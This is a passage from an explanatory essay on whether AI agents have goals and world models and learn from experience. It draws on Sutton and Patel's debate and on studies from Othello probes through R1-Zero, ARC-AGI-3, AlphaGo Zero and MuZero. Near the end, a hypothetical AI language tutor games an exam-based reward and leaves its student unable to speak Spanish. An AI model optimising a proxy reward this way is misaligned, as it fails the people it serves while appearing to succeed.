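For the door, the error is at most 0.07 when the goals have 101 subgoals and the agent is at least 90 per cent as successful as the best one. Richens and colleagues also tested a version of the method in a small simulated world with 20 states. The recovered model became more accurate as the agent learned to handle longer goals, even though the agent failed completely at some of them.

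Short-sighted agents are an exception. An agent that only has to succeed on its next step needs to know which action is most likely to work, but not how likely. For example, it would push a door whether pushing worked 70 per cent of the time and pulling 20 per cent, or pushing 51 per cent and pulling 50 per cent. Richens and colleagues proved that nobody can recover useful estimates of these probabilities from such an agent's choices.

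*General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (2026) extends the theorem to agents that act partly at random and to worlds they can't fully see. It also points out that the bets in the original proof test whether the agent can tell which event is more likely, more than whether it can find its way around. The result also depends on what the agent can observe. If every state looked the same, an agent could be optimal without knowing the probabilities, because it couldn't use them.

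Richens and colleagues acknowledge that an agent's choices can contain this knowledge without the agent planning with it. The theorem is therefore compatible with Sutton and Barto's description of the transition model as optional. A designer can leave the model out, but an agent that becomes good at many long goals will have learned the same information in another part of the agent.

The theorem starts from an agent that already pursues goals, so it doesn't show that learning to predict would produce goals. The maze robot without a reward could predict perfectly and still ignore the food. A supporter of prediction can reply that the model is the hard part and the goal is easy to add. Richens and colleagues note that an accurate model is enough to work out a good policy for any well-defined objective, and V-JEPA 2-AC took its goals from pictures, though somebody had to choose them.

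## Do language models have goals, a model of the world and the ability to learn?

Companies have spent several years trying to add goals to language models, so if a goal is easy to add to a predictor, these models should have one. Sutton and Patel argued about this for much of their 2025 interview.

### What Sutton and Patel disagreed about

Sutton first argued that predicting the next word isn't a goal, because the prediction doesn't influence what the next word will be. Patel accepted that it isn't a goal about the external world.

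He still thought that imitation gives a model a good prior, meaning a reasonable starting point, because a model trained on examples of people solving problems will get some answers right and can then improve through experience. Sutton replied that a prior is an initial belief about some truth, and that without a goal there is no right thing to say, and so no truth for the prior to be about.

That reply no longer works once somebody adds a goal. What a model learned by copying can turn out to be useful once it is rewarded for correct answers, just as a woman who picked up French by overhearing her neighbours, with no purpose in mind, has a head start when she needs to order lunch in Paris.

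Sutton's second argument was that language models copy people, who have a model of the world, without having one themselves. He told Patel that language models can predict what a person would say but not what will happen. Patel thought that imitating trillions of words required a model of the world. He added that you can ask a language model how a user is likely to respond.

The gap between what people say and what happens is smaller than Sutton suggests, because a lot of text records events. A model that predicts the next line of a weather log is predicting the weather. The gap matters where people are mistaken or have written nothing. If most writers believed that heavy balls fall much faster than light ones, a model could predict their sentences perfectly and still be wrong about how balls fall.

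Sutton's third argument was about surprise. He didn't count the answer to Patel's question about the user as a real prediction, because the model won't change if the user says something else. Its weights do stay the same, but its behaviour can change, as the nut allergy example showed.

Patel then asked why reinforcement learning couldn't supply what was missing. Language models had recently reached gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad, and he thought such a model had the goal of solving the problems. Sutton agreed that in mathematics "they can have a goal to find the proof". But he said mathematics is more like ordinary planning, whereas the consequences of actions in the physical world have to be learned. He made the same distinction to Sequoia Capital in 2026. In a board game we already know what each move does, and in mathematics the proof-checking language Lean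 determines how each step changes the proof.

Sutton conceded more here than he made it sound. If a reward for valid proofs can give a model a goal, so can a reward for programs that pass their tests or for travel bookings that go through. His remaining objection is about the model's knowledge, since he says it doesn't know what its actions will lead to.

His 2026 estimate covers only the fluent use of language. He called language models an amazing scientific breakthrough, and said that fluent language use is about 20 per cent or a quarter of intelligence. He offered no measurement for this, and it's unclear how to apply it to a model that uses language to do something else. For example, if a model writes a program that steers a robot through a building, only part of that achievement is linguistic.

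### From text predictor to agent

A model that has only been pretrained continues text. If you give it a question, it may respond with four more, because that is how an exam paper continues. Sutton's first argument applies well to this system.

Developers then usually train the model further by reinforcement learning. The model writes answers, a program or a person scores them, and the training makes high-scoring answers more likely. The model's answers now have consequences, at least during training, and the scores define a good answer.

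The same model can also run as an agent with tools. It then writes some commands, such as "open this file" or "run this test", among its other words. Another program carries them out and adds the results to the model's context, so what the model reads next depends on what it did. Such a system fits reinforcement learning's definition of an agent. Its context serves as the state, and its weights determine the policy. But it usually receives no reward while people are using it, and its weights stay the same.

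A model can't influence the text it receives during pretraining, but it can when it acts as an agent. For example, when an agent deletes a file, its action produces the confirmation it reads next.

### The board inside an Othello network

In 2023, Kenneth Li and colleagues tested whether a network trained only to predict the next entry in a record learns anything about what the record describes. They used Othello, a game in which players place discs on a board of 64 squares and flip their opponent's discs. The network was trained on 20 million computer-generated games, each written as a list of the squares played. It never saw a board or the rules. After training, its top prediction was an illegal move about once in 10,000 times.

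The network could not have learned to predict legal moves just by memorising games. Othello has four possible first moves, and the researchers trained another network on data that excluded every game beginning with one of them. This network still predicted legal moves almost perfectly in the excluded games.

To find out whether the original network represented the board internally, the researchers trained a second, much smaller network, called a probe, to predict from the first network's internal activity whether each square was black, white or empty. It was right about more than 98 per cent of squares. But a probe can find information that the network never uses, so the researchers also changed the activity until the probe's output showed a different disc on one square. The network then mostly predicted moves that were legal on the altered board, even when no real game could have led to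 that board. In *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents*, Arghal, Chen and colleagues (2026) therefore describe the board representation as causally relevant.

Neel Nanda and colleagues later found that a much simpler probe works if its labels are "mine" and "theirs" instead of black and white. This makes sense because the legal moves depend on whose turn it is.

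The experiment weakens Sutton's second argument. The program that generated the games kept track of a board, and the network only imitated its moves. To imitate them well, the network had to work out the board. A system can therefore acquire a model of the world by imitating something that has one.

### Good directions from a bad map

A network can also predict well with a poor model of the world. In 2024, Keyon Vafa and colleagues trained networks on turn-by-turn directions for New York taxi rides. The networks almost always suggested a possible turn, and they usually produced a complete, valid route.

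The researchers then checked whether these directions fitted any possible map. If two taxis reach the same corner by different streets and have the same destination, the same routes should be open to both. If they are at different corners, some routes should differ. The networks often failed these tests. The researchers also reconstructed the map that a network's directions implied, and it included streets that don't exist, some of which would have to pass over other streets. The mistakes mattered when a trip didn't go as planned. In one test, rare unexpected detours cut the success rate from nearly 100 per cent to 67 per cent.

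Networks trained on random routes did better than those trained on the shortest routes, although their maps also had faults. Vafa and colleagues found the same contrast in Othello, where a network trained on random games passed their tests and one trained on games between strong players did much worse. Good players avoid bad positions and a driver on the shortest route never takes a wrong turn, so their records, like those of the careful driver who never leaves her lane, show little of what happens after a mistake.

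Sutton had given Patel a general reason to expect this. He said that training finds a solution to the problems the network has seen, but if several solutions fit, nothing in the training favours one that also works elsewhere. This explanation fits both results, since many false maps of New York agree with the true one on the shortest routes, while very few false versions of Othello agree with the real rules over 20 million random games. It also suggests a remedy that Sutton doesn't emphasise, which is to record more varied behaviour without necessarily letting the network choose its own moves.

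In 2025 Vafa and another group of colleagues tested whether a network that predicts orbits also learns the law behind them. They trained a network on the orbits of planets in simulated solar systems, and it predicted the planets' positions extremely well. Then they trained it briefly to predict the forces on the planets. The predicted forces didn't follow Newton's law of gravitation, and the formula that fitted them best changed from one sample of solar systems to another. The network's orbit predictions were roughly like the work of Johannes Kepler, who described the planets' orbits without having the law that explains them.

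Sutton told Patel that a world model would let a system predict what will happen. The orbit network can do this, so it has a world model in his sense. Its knowledge doesn't carry over to a new question, and Sutton would be right to care about that. But how well knowledge carries over is a matter of degree, and people's knowledge often fails to carry over too. For example, many drivers who know the way to work would be lost two streets off that route.

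### An agent looking for a square

Arghal and colleagues gave a language model a goal and studied both its behaviour and its internal activity. They used GPT-OSS-20B, a fairly small model whose weights OpenAI has published. The model received a text grid showing walls, its own position and a goal square, and chose one step at a time. The grids ranged from 7 by 7 to 15 by 15 squares, and from completely open to maze-like.

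The researchers let the model see the whole grid because language-model agents, including the most advanced ones they tried, did badly when they could see only part of it. Those agents often returned to places they had already explored. This is a weakness in what Sutton calls perception, since the agent had to work out the layout of the grid from what it had already seen.

On the smallest grids, 97.3 per cent of the model's steps lay on a shortest path to the goal, falling to 78.7 per cent on the largest. On completely open grids, every step was on a shortest path, compared with 66.6 per cent in mazes. Rotating the grid, reflecting it, or swapping the start with the goal made no significant difference, so the model wasn't just relying on a habit such as moving right and down.

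In another set of grids, a locked door blocked the way and the model had to fetch a key first. It succeeded every time. When the researchers removed the door but left the key, the model still picked up the useless key in 17 per cent of runs, and three quarters of its wrong steps took it toward the key. When two paths were equally short and only one had a key on it, the model collected the key in 67.3 per cent of runs. Arghal and colleagues suspect that the model associates keys with progress because of the games described in its training text.

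These results meet a fairly demanding test for having a goal, because the model heads for the goal wherever it is and fetches the key when a door blocks the way. Its actions change its position, so the goal is also about the world in Sutton's sense, though that world is very small. But the model can still be drawn to a useless key, much as a rat may return to where the water used to be.

The internal evidence is less clear. A probe identified about 70 per cent of the squares correctly from the model's activity. It usually placed the agent and the goal in the right area, but showed the walls only vaguely. On average, 82.5 per cent of the model's steps made sense on this blurred map. Of the steps that were wrong on the real grid, 57.9 per cent would have been right on the blurred map. Arghal and colleagues take this as a sign that many failures came from a poor picture of the grid and not from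 the lack of a goal.

That may be too generous, because two of the four directions on an open grid usually lead toward the goal, so even a random mistake can fit a slightly wrong map. The model's steps also matched the real grid more often than the decoded one, which suggests that the probe missed some of what the model was using. Arghal and colleagues got a better match by allowing several possible positions for the agent and the goal, but more steps count as correct when there are more positions to choose from.

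They also tried to predict the model's next steps from its activity. Using activity from just before it acted, they could predict the next step 66.5 per cent of the time, compared with 41.5 per cent using activity from before it started to reason. The earlier activity was more informative about longer sequences. They could use it to predict the first five steps correctly in 7.3 per cent of cases, compared with about 0.1 per cent by guessing. The model therefore seems to have a rough plan before it starts writing out its reasoning.

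Unlike Li's team with the Othello network, Arghal and colleagues could not reliably change the model's behaviour by altering its activity in one place. Their changes had an effect only when applied to every layer at once. The model's behaviour is still good evidence that it pursues the goal in its prompt, but the study doesn't show that the map the researchers decoded guides that behaviour.

### What reinforcement learning adds

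The model on the grid got its goal from a prompt. Reinforcement learning goes further and changes the model's weights according to whether it succeeds. In January 2025, the Chinese company DeepSeek published an influential example, a model called R1-Zero. It started from a pretrained model and learned to solve problems in subjects such as mathematics and programming, with rewards for correct answers and for putting them in the required format. It had no worked solutions to copy during this stage.

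For each problem, the model writes a group of answers, and the training compares each answer with the group:

advantage = (reward − average reward of the group) / standard deviation of the group

The advantage replaces G − b in the policy gradient. Suppose the model writes 16 answers, and the 4 correct ones get a reward of 1 while the rest get 0. The average is 0.25 and the standard deviation is about 0.43, so each correct answer has an advantage of about +1.73 and each wrong one about −0.58. Training makes the words of the correct answers more likely and the words of the wrong answers less likely.

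On the 2024 AIME, a difficult American mathematics competition, the share of problems R1-Zero solved on the first attempt rose from 15.6 to 71.0 per cent. Its answers also became much longer, and it began to stop, check its work and try another approach. During training, it had a goal in the same sense that a chess program learning from wins and losses has one.

The formula also shows why Patel considers imitation a good starting point. If all 16 answers are wrong, every reward equals the average and the model learns nothing from the problem. A model that is right once in 100 attempts will have at least one success in about 15 per cent of its groups, but a model that is right once in a million attempts will have one in only about one group in 62,500. A program that picked words at random would practically never produce a correct proof, so it would have nothing to reinforce. Sutton can reply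 that a learner with a good value function doesn't have to wait for complete success, but R1-Zero managed without a value function because pretraining had already made correct answers frequent enough to reinforce.

Yang Yue and colleagues asked later in 2025 whether such training teaches a model anything new. They gave models many attempts at each problem and counted it as solved if any attempt was correct. With one attempt, the models trained by reinforcement learning were clearly better than the pretrained models they came from. With hundreds of attempts, the pretrained models caught up and often solved more problems.

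A made-up example shows how this can happen. Suppose a pretrained model has a 5 per cent chance of solving each of 100 problems. It will solve about 5 with one attempt at each, and practically all of them with 256. Suppose that after reinforcement learning it solves 80 of the problems 95 per cent of the time and never solves the other 20. It will then solve about 76 with one attempt at each, but no more than 80 with 256. Training has made the model far more reliable on most of the problems but left it unable to solve 20 that it could solve before.

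Yue and colleagues concluded that reinforcement learning mostly makes a model better at finding answers it could already produce. Training it on a stronger model's solutions, however, did let it solve new problems. If that is generally true, a language model's abilities depend heavily on the human text it was first trained on, as Sutton suspects.

However, this comparison is less informative when models get many attempts, because they can reach the right answer by chance. AIME answers are whole numbers from 0 to 999, so 256 blind guesses would have about a 23 per cent chance of including the right answer to a given problem. Yue and colleagues checked some of the reasoning by hand and found valid solutions, and they got similar results in programming, where guessing is much harder. But when Xumeng Wen and colleagues counted an attempt only if its reasoning was also correct, the models trained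 by reinforcement learning stayed ahead even with many attempts.

The length of training may matter too. Mingjie Liu and colleagues at Nvidia trained a small model for more than 2,000 steps on a wide range of tasks. It learned to solve some logic puzzles that the original model had failed at every attempt. But Fang Wu and colleagues found that a model usually loses more correct solutions than it gains from such training. Most of these experiments used small models and short problems, so they don't settle what happens when a company trains a much larger model for longer.

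Even if reinforcement learning only made models more reliable, it would give them new abilities on long tasks. Suppose a task takes 20 steps and a single mistake ruins it. A model that gets each step right 95 per cent of the time will finish about 36 per cent of its runs. A model that gets each step right 5 per cent of the time will finish about one run in 10²⁶. The second model can do every step in Yue's sense, since it would succeed within a few hundred attempts, but it can't do the whole task unless it gets feedback after each step on whether that step was right.

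### Games without instructions

Unlike most mathematics problems, the games in ARC-AGI-3, a test from the non-profit ARC Prize Foundation, come without a stated goal. The player sees a coloured grid and has a few possible actions, but isn't told the rules or what counts as winning. *ARC-AGI-3* (2026), the paper that introduced the games, says that the test measures how efficiently a system picks up new skills by exploring, forming a model, working out the goal and planning. These abilities cover much of Sutton's list.

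The scoring depends on how many actions a player takes. According to *VISTA* (2026), a study of language models on the public games, a completed level earns full credit if the player uses as many actions as the human baseline. It earns up to 115 per cent with fewer actions and partial credit with more. An unfinished level earns nothing, and later levels carry more weight. A player who tries everything until something works will therefore score badly.

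When the test came out in March 2026, the best score by a leading model was 0.50 per cent (corrected in April). On 24 July, ARC Prize's *Claude Opus 5* (2026) reported 30.16 per cent for a model from Anthropic. On 3 September, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7 per cent under the same general conditions and 99.9 per cent with OpenAI's own method of managing the model's context.

The two figures come from different harnesses, the programs that connect a model to the game. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* explains that the Standard harness lets a model keep any notes it writes. The Provider Adapter harness also keeps the model's private reasoning from one request to the next, and shortens long conversations so the model can keep using its earlier work.

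In July, OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) reported that an earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol, scored 13.3 per cent on the public games with the official harness. That harness discarded the model's private reasoning after every action and dropped the oldest messages once the conversation became too long, so the model had the same problem as a robot that forgets the lamp before it reaches the junction. When the researchers kept the reasoning and summarised old messages instead, the score rose to 38.3 per cent. They estimated that the average human tester scored 48 per cent.

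For Astra, memory made more difference than the amount of reasoning. With the Standard harness, raising its reasoning effort from "none" to the maximum increased its score from 35.2 to 62.7 per cent. With the other harness, it scored 96.7 per cent even at "none".

Live Science's *OpenAI claims we've entered the AGI era* reports the criticism that Astra's highest score relied on proprietary software that rival developers can't use. François Chollet, who created the ARC tests, was more lenient when he discussed the earlier OpenAI result with The Decoder. He said general settings are fair if every customer can use them and the company did not develop them for this test, but he would exclude a harness that contained knowledge about the games. The 62.7 per cent score is better for comparing companies, while the 99.9 per cent score is more informative about what a language-model agent can do with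 a good memory.

Astra also learned from few actions. ARC Prize had tested about 500 members of the public, and its baseline for each level was the median number of actions taken by those who completed it. With the Provider Adapter harness and maximum effort, Astra beat that baseline on 96 per cent of levels and used 51.7 per cent fewer actions per level on average. ARC Prize had expected people to remain clearly more efficient than machines, even after machines could finish the games.

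The result is directly relevant to Sutton's 2026 claim to Sequoia Capital that the field had no examples of a system that learns a model and then plans with it. He admitted that somebody could probably find an odd counterexample. Javed narrowed the claim to systems that discover their own abstractions, a skill he said was "totally missing" from current systems.

Astra appears to have a model of the world, at least in these games. In its notes, it invented a shorthand for objects, rules and planned moves. In a separate test, ARC Prize let it write and run programs. For a maze game with guards, Astra first wrote a program for finding its way, then added rules for combat, then a model of how the guards moved. It also wrote a program that compared its predictions with what happened in the game. Together, these programs come close to what Sutton wants from a transition model, including the ability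 to notice when a prediction fails. ARC Prize (2026) reports that a much smaller open model, which had won the June stage of the foundation's competition, also played by writing and running code.

Some of Astra's abstractions surely came from text. A system trained on text about thousands of games will soon identify a moving figure as a possible guard, just as GPT-OSS-20B identified a key as probably worth having. But Astra still had to learn how these particular guards moved, and human players also bring expectations to a game.

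ARC Prize does not claim that Astra has general intelligence. The games are deterministic and have fixed rules and a definite end, unlike most of life. Astra also had a set purpose, which was to complete levels, though it had to find out what completing each one required. According to OpenAI, the only feedback after an action is the new grid and the number of the current level. The number goes up when the player finishes a level, so it works much like a rare reward.

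Astra's weights almost certainly stayed the same while it played. ARC Prize does not say so, but it describes in detail what each harness carries forward: notes, reasoning and shortened conversations. OpenAI's two settings also affect only the conversation. So the model seems to have explored, found the goal and corrected its mistakes entirely in its state, which in Javed's usage means it adapted to each game without learning.

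That usage is consistent, but it implies that a system hasn't learned a game even when it started without the rules and ended up playing more efficiently than most people. Sutton's point about weights is stronger when applied to learning across games. If nobody saves Astra's notes, it will start its hundredth game with the same abilities it had at the start of its first. A person would probably have become better at unfamiliar games by then, and ARC-AGI-3 doesn't test for that improvement.

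## Do machines learn more from their own experience than from human examples?

Many game-playing programs get better from one game to the next because they keep training on the games they play. One of them, DeepMind's AlphaGo Zero, allows a clean comparison between learning from experience and learning from people. In *Mastering the Game of Go without Human Knowledge* (2017), Silver, Schrittwieser and colleagues trained the same kind of neural network in two ways. One network learned from human games on an internet server, while the other started with random moves and learned only by playing against itself.

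When the researchers tested both networks on professional players' moves, the human-trained network predicted 54.3 per cent of them and the self-taught one 49.0 per cent. Yet the self-taught program was beating the human-trained one within 24 hours of starting to learn. A professional's move isn't always the best one, so a network can be worse at predicting professionals but better at Go. However, the human-trained network learned from amateur games, and one trained on professional games might have done better against the self-taught program.

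The match results are harder to interpret. After three days of training, AlphaGo Zero won 100 games out of 100 against the version of AlphaGo that had defeated the champion Lee Sedol, but AlphaGo Zero also had a better network. The researchers found that two changes to the network's design were each worth around 600 points on the Elo scale, where a lead of 200 points means winning about 75 per cent of games. A larger AlphaGo Zero, trained for 40 days, beat AlphaGo Master by 89 games to 11. Master had the same network design and learning algorithm and had started from human games, but it also used hand-designed features, so the match doesn't isolate the effect of the human games.

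### Copying a better version of itself

AlphaGo Zero's network learns largely by copying, but it copies the results of its own search. Before each move, the program explores 1,600 continuations, returning most often to moves that turn out well and sometimes trying ones it has neglected. Suppose the network gives three moves probabilities of 60, 30 and 10 per cent, and the search then tries them 300, 1,200 and 100 times. The search prefers the second move, so training pushes the network toward 19, 75 and 6 per cent. It also pushes the network's prediction of the result toward the actual result. Leaving out a term that keeps the weights small, the quantity to reduce is

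(z − v)² − Σ π log p

Here z is the result of the game, +1 or −1, and v is the network's prediction of it. For each move, π is the search's probability and p is the network's.

The second term is the formula for imitating a human master, except that the network imitates the search instead. The researchers used the same formula to train the network that learned from human games, setting π to 1 for the move the person had played and giving much less weight to the result. So the main difference was where the target came from. Recorded human moves stay the same, but as the network improves, it guides a better search, which then gives the network a better target.

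The search also matters during play. The larger AlphaGo Zero had a rating of 5,185 with search, but only 3,055 when the network played its most probable move without searching. The lower rating was slightly below that of the AlphaGo version that beat the European champion in 2015. Much of the program's strength therefore came from looking ahead, which it could do perfectly because the researchers had given it the rules.

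AlphaGo Zero also needed many games, playing 4.9 million in the first three days. A person who played ten games a day for fifty years would play 182,500. The program rediscovered many standard corner sequences and came to choose some that professionals didn't know, but it was slow to learn ladders, long capturing sequences that people learn as beginners. It learned more from its own games than from amateurs' games, but it didn't learn more per game than a person does.

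### The case against relying on human data

Sutton (2019) argued in *The Bitter Lesson* that search and learning, general methods that can use ever more computation, eventually win by a large margin. Researchers are tempted to build in their own knowledge of a problem because it helps quickly, but their progress then levels off and more general methods overtake them as computation gets cheaper. In 1997, for example, a chess program based on deep search beat the world champion, to the dismay of researchers who had tried to program an understanding of chess. General methods also won out in Go twenty years later.

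Sutton's examples are good evidence against writing knowledge into programs by hand, but they provide little evidence against learning from human examples. He also counts modern speech recognition and computer vision as successes, and those systems mostly learned from recordings and photographs that people had transcribed or labelled. Sutton told Sequoia Capital that language models are both a positive and a negative example of the bitter lesson, because they are a way to use huge amounts of computation, but the internet is finite and will eventually hold them back.

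In *Welcome to the Era of Experience*, Silver and Sutton (2025) argue that developers have used up most of the human data that could improve a strong model, or will soon, and that human data can't contain theorems or technologies people haven't yet discovered. They say an agent's own experience has neither limit, because as the agent improves, it reaches new situations and produces more useful data.

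They have a similar objection to human judges. An expert who scores a cake recipe by reading it will reject a good recipe that looks strange, so an agent that learns from the expert's scores will never discover it. They would rather someone bake the cake and report how it tastes. The reward would still come from a person, but it would depend on how the cake turned out.

Imitation is less limited than they suggest, because a program can play better than everyone it copies. Suppose three out of five weak players find the best move in a position and the other two make different mistakes. A program that always plays the most common move will then play the best one. In 2024, Edwin Zhang and colleagues trained a chess network on games by players rated no higher than 1,000, and it played at about 1,500 when it stuck to its most probable moves. But this works only if enough of the players find the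 good move, so copying wouldn't have produced the corner sequences that no professional had thought of.

Silver and Sutton also wrote that progress from human data alone was "demonstrably slowing". Leading language models are now trained with both human data and reinforcement learning, so we can't judge that claim from their progress since 2025.

### StarCraft and Minecraft

A program can start learning Go by playing at random because even random games end with a score that decides the winner. Self-play also guarantees an opponent at the right level.

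The video game StarCraft II is harder to learn without human examples, because a player has roughly 10²⁶ possible actions at each step and must build up an economy and an army long before winning. DeepMind's AlphaStar, which Oriol Vinyals and colleagues described in 2019, therefore began by imitating the play in 971,000 recorded human games. That made it better than about 84 per cent of ranked players. Reinforcement learning against other versions of itself then made it better than 99.8 per cent.

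The researchers also trained agents without some of these ingredients, and the one with no human data was far weaker. Even during reinforcement learning, they kept AlphaStar's policy close to human play and rewarded it for constructing buildings in the same order as human players, because it would otherwise have been unlikely to discover or keep many good strategies. AlphaStar needed its own experience to become an exceptional player, but it would not have become a strong one without human games.

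The evidence from Minecraft is mixed. A player who wants a diamond must first collect wood, make tools, and find and smelt iron. In 2022, Bowen Baker and colleagues at OpenAI paid people to play for about 2,000 hours while a program recorded their keypresses and mouse movements. The researchers trained a network on these recordings to work out from video which keys a player had pressed, then used it to label 70,000 hours of video from the internet. A second network learned to copy the players in the labelled videos. After further training by reinforcement learning, it made a diamond pickaxe in 2.5 per cent of ten-minute games. A network that started with random weights earned almost no reward from the same reinforcement learning.

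A year later, Danijar Hafner and colleagues' DreamerV3 found diamonds without human recordings. It learned a transition model from its own play and improved its policy by practising inside the model. This shows that human examples aren't necessary for the task, but DreamerV3 had an easier version of it. It chose from a short list of actions, some of which crafted a tool in a single step, whereas the OpenAI agent had to move a mouse through the game's menus. Hafner's team also made blocks easier to break.

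Both teams gave rewards for useful items along the way, such as a wooden pickaxe or an iron ingot, and somebody who knew Minecraft had to choose those items. DreamerV3 had no human examples, but it still got human help through its reward, of the kind Sutton warns against in chess.

### What AlphaProof learned from people

Silver and Sutton's main evidence that the new era has begun is AlphaProof, a DeepMind system that proves theorems in the language Lean. They say it started with around 100,000 formal proofs written by people and then generated another 100 million, a ratio that makes the human contribution look smaller than it was.

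AlphaProof started as a language model pretrained on computer code and mathematical text. It then learned from human proofs which next steps are plausible. For reinforcement learning, the researchers had a language model translate a large collection of human-written problems into millions of statements in Lean. AlphaProof tried to prove or disprove them, Lean checked each attempt, and the successes became training data. People therefore supplied the first examples and most of the problems, and AlphaProof found most of the proofs.

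At the 2024 International Mathematical Olympiad, AlphaProof solved three of the five non-geometry problems. Together with a separate geometry program, that was enough for a silver-medal score. But nobody entered a version trained without human mathematics, so we can't tell from this result how much AlphaProof's performance depended on it.

For each of the hardest problems, AlphaProof generated variations and trained on them for days before answering. Its weights changed while it worked on a single question, which is much closer to Sutton's idea of learning than a language model taking notes is. But Sutton hasn't always insisted on weight changes. In a footnote, he and Silver say that a reinforcement learner may adapt "by any means", including in its context. By that definition, GPT-6 Astra was learning when it worked out the rules of the ARC games.

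More recently, the company Induction Labs let a model explore a command-line terminal and choose which situations to reach, according to IBTimes UK's *David Li's AI Experiment Let the Model Choose What to Explore*. The company says the model reached up to five times as many different states as one with a fixed policy. It then trained a world model only on this experience, and reports that the world model predicted the terminal's behaviour better than OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol did.

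This would be impressive if independent researchers confirmed it, but the article is promotional and the comparison is with a general-purpose model. A fairer comparison would be with the same model trained on an equal amount of human terminal use. The company says only that this stage of training had no human supervision, so earlier stages may have had some.

### Millions of attempts

All the systems with well-documented results had something that a robot in a kitchen doesn't have.

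| System | Human examples | Where it practised | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaGo Zero | None | Go, with the rules supplied | Winning |
| AlphaStar | 971,000 games | StarCraft II | Winning, and following human build orders |
| OpenAI's Minecraft agent | 70,000 hours of video | Minecraft | Items on a list |
| DreamerV3 | None | Minecraft, with simpler controls | Items on a list |
| AlphaProof | Text, code and formal proofs | Lean | Valid proofs |

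Each system could practise as often as its developers could afford, start again after a failure and learn clearly whether it had succeeded. AlphaGo Zero played 4.9 million games in three days, or about 19 a second. A robot that needed a minute for each attempt would take more than nine years to make as many. A hundred robots could do it in about five weeks, but their failed attempts would damage many of the objects they handled.

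Silver and Sutton admit that earlier agents that learned from their own experience never moved from simulation to "open-ended problems with a plurality of seemingly ill-defined rewards". They propose letting each user state a goal, such as getting fitter, and having a neural network turn it into a reward based on measurements like heart rate, sleep and steps. If the user is unhappy with the results, the network changes the reward. They hope that a little human feedback can direct a lot of learning from experience.

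The proposal is sensible, but the feedback may come late. Suppose an AI language tutor is rewarded for its student's exam results and drills her on old papers. She passes and is pleased, but six months later, on a trip to Madrid, she finds she can't order dinner in Spanish. By then the tutor has had hundreds of lessons' worth of misleading rewards. Slow feedback also limits how fast such agents can improve. Silver and Sutton point out that no amount of computation can complete a drug trial overnight. They present this as a safety benefit, since it might slow down a self-improving AI, but it is also a reason to doubt that learning from experience will scale in the physical world as it did in Go.

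Some systems have learned without a simulator. In 2022, Philipp Wu and colleagues ran an earlier version of Dreamer on a four-legged robot that started on its back. It learned to roll over, stand up and walk in about an hour. When the researchers started pushing it, the robot took another ten minutes to learn to keep its balance or get back up. Lyft's matching system has also learned from real passengers for years. Learning from experience can therefore work outside games, but both systems had a narrow task and a reward that was easy to measure.

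### Learning a model and planning with it

A robot that learns a good transition model needs fewer real attempts because it can make most of its mistakes in simulation. So it matters whether Sutton was right that the field has no examples of a system that learns a model and then plans with it.

Taken literally, Sutton's claim was wrong, and his own work provides one of the counterexamples. In 1990 he introduced Dyna, which learns what follows each action and uses that knowledge to practise with imagined steps between real ones. In a small maze in his textbook with Barto, an agent that took fifty imagined steps for every real one found a near-perfect route in about three runs, compared with about 25 for an agent that took none.

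DeepMind's MuZero, which Julian Schrittwieser and colleagues introduced in 2019, did this on a much larger scale. It searches ahead much as AlphaGo Zero does, but with a learned model instead of the rules. One network turns the board or screen into a list of numbers. A second predicts how a move will change that list and what reward will follow, and a third estimates the value of the new position and suggests moves. Training doesn't require the numbers to describe the board, only to lead to good predictions. MuZero matched its predecessor AlphaZero at chess, shogi and Go, and set a new record across 57 Atari games. Silver and Sutton cite both Dyna and MuZero for planning with a model.

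Javed's qualification, that no system does this with abstractions it discovered itself, is easier to defend but also needs narrowing. MuZero discovered its own way of describing a position, which is an abstraction, but its model moves forward one action at a time. This is what Javed objects to in Sequoia Capital's interview, where he complains about models of "the next second or next millisecond". Somebody planning a trip to another city thinks about getting to the airport and catching the flight, not about individual muscle movements.

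Longer steps have two practical advantages. Small errors in one-step predictions add up over a long chain, just as an agent's mistakes do over a long task. The number of possible plans also grows exponentially with the number of steps. With four actions to choose from, there are about a trillion sequences of twenty actions.

Hafner and colleagues came close to a counterexample in 2022 with a program called Director. Its upper level chooses a goal every few steps, using descriptions the program has learned, and its lower level learns how to reach the goal. But Director's model still predicts one step at a time, whereas Sutton wants the model itself to predict the result of many steps at once.

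### From features to plans

Sutton's tool for this is the option, which he, Doina Precup and Satinder Singh introduced in 1999. An option is a way of behaving that lasts for a while, such as walking to the lift. It specifies where the behaviour can start, the policy to follow and when to stop. A model of the option predicts where the agent will end up and how much reward it will collect on the way. The agent can then rate the whole option at once:

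value of the option = reward on the way + γᵏ × value of the final state

Here k is the number of steps the option takes, and the reward along the way is already discounted. If the outcome is uncertain, the agent averages over the possibilities. Suppose the walk to the lift takes 20 steps and brings no reward, the discount is 0.98 and being at the lift is worth 10. The option is then worth 0.98²⁰ × 10, or about 6.7, and the agent can work this out with one prediction instead of twenty.

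In the 1999 experiments, the researchers supplied the options, which took the agent to the doorways of a small grid of rooms. An agent in the real world would have to invent its own options. Javed gave Sequoia Capital the example of elite athletes, who often have odd names, or no names at all, for very specific movements that nobody could have fully listed for them in advance.

Sutton's proposal for how a machine could do this is called OaK, for "options and knowledge". Amii's *The OaK Architecture* (2025) describes it as an agent in which every part learns continually, every weight has its own learned step size, and new abstractions keep forming in five stages. A made-up delivery robot shows how the stages fit together:

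1. The robot builds new features out of old ones and ranks them by usefulness. One of the best is a feature that is high whenever it is next to the lift.
2. It sets itself the subproblem of making that feature high.
3. By practising, it learns an option that solves the subproblem, so it can now get to the lift from anywhere on the floor.
4. It learns a model of the option. From the post room, for example, the walk takes 40 seconds and ends at the lift 95 per cent of the time.
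5. It plans with the model, and can now consider "go to the lift, then to room 12" without imagining every turn of its wheels.

The robot records which features and options help. It drops the useless ones and builds new features from the rest, so the next round can produce larger abstractions.

The subproblems have to be chosen carefully. In 2023, Sutton, Marlos Machado and colleagues proposed that the agent should keep its ordinary reward while solving a subproblem and get a bonus for the feature when it stops. Suppose the robot loses 20 units of reward if it takes the shortest way to the lift, across a wet floor, and 12 if it takes a longer way. With a bonus of 30 for reaching the lift, it ends up with 10 units by the short way and 18 by the long way, so it learns the long way. If its only aim were to get there quickly, it would learn the short way, which it should hardly ever use. In small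 grid worlds, options from such subproblems were much more useful for planning than options from several earlier methods.

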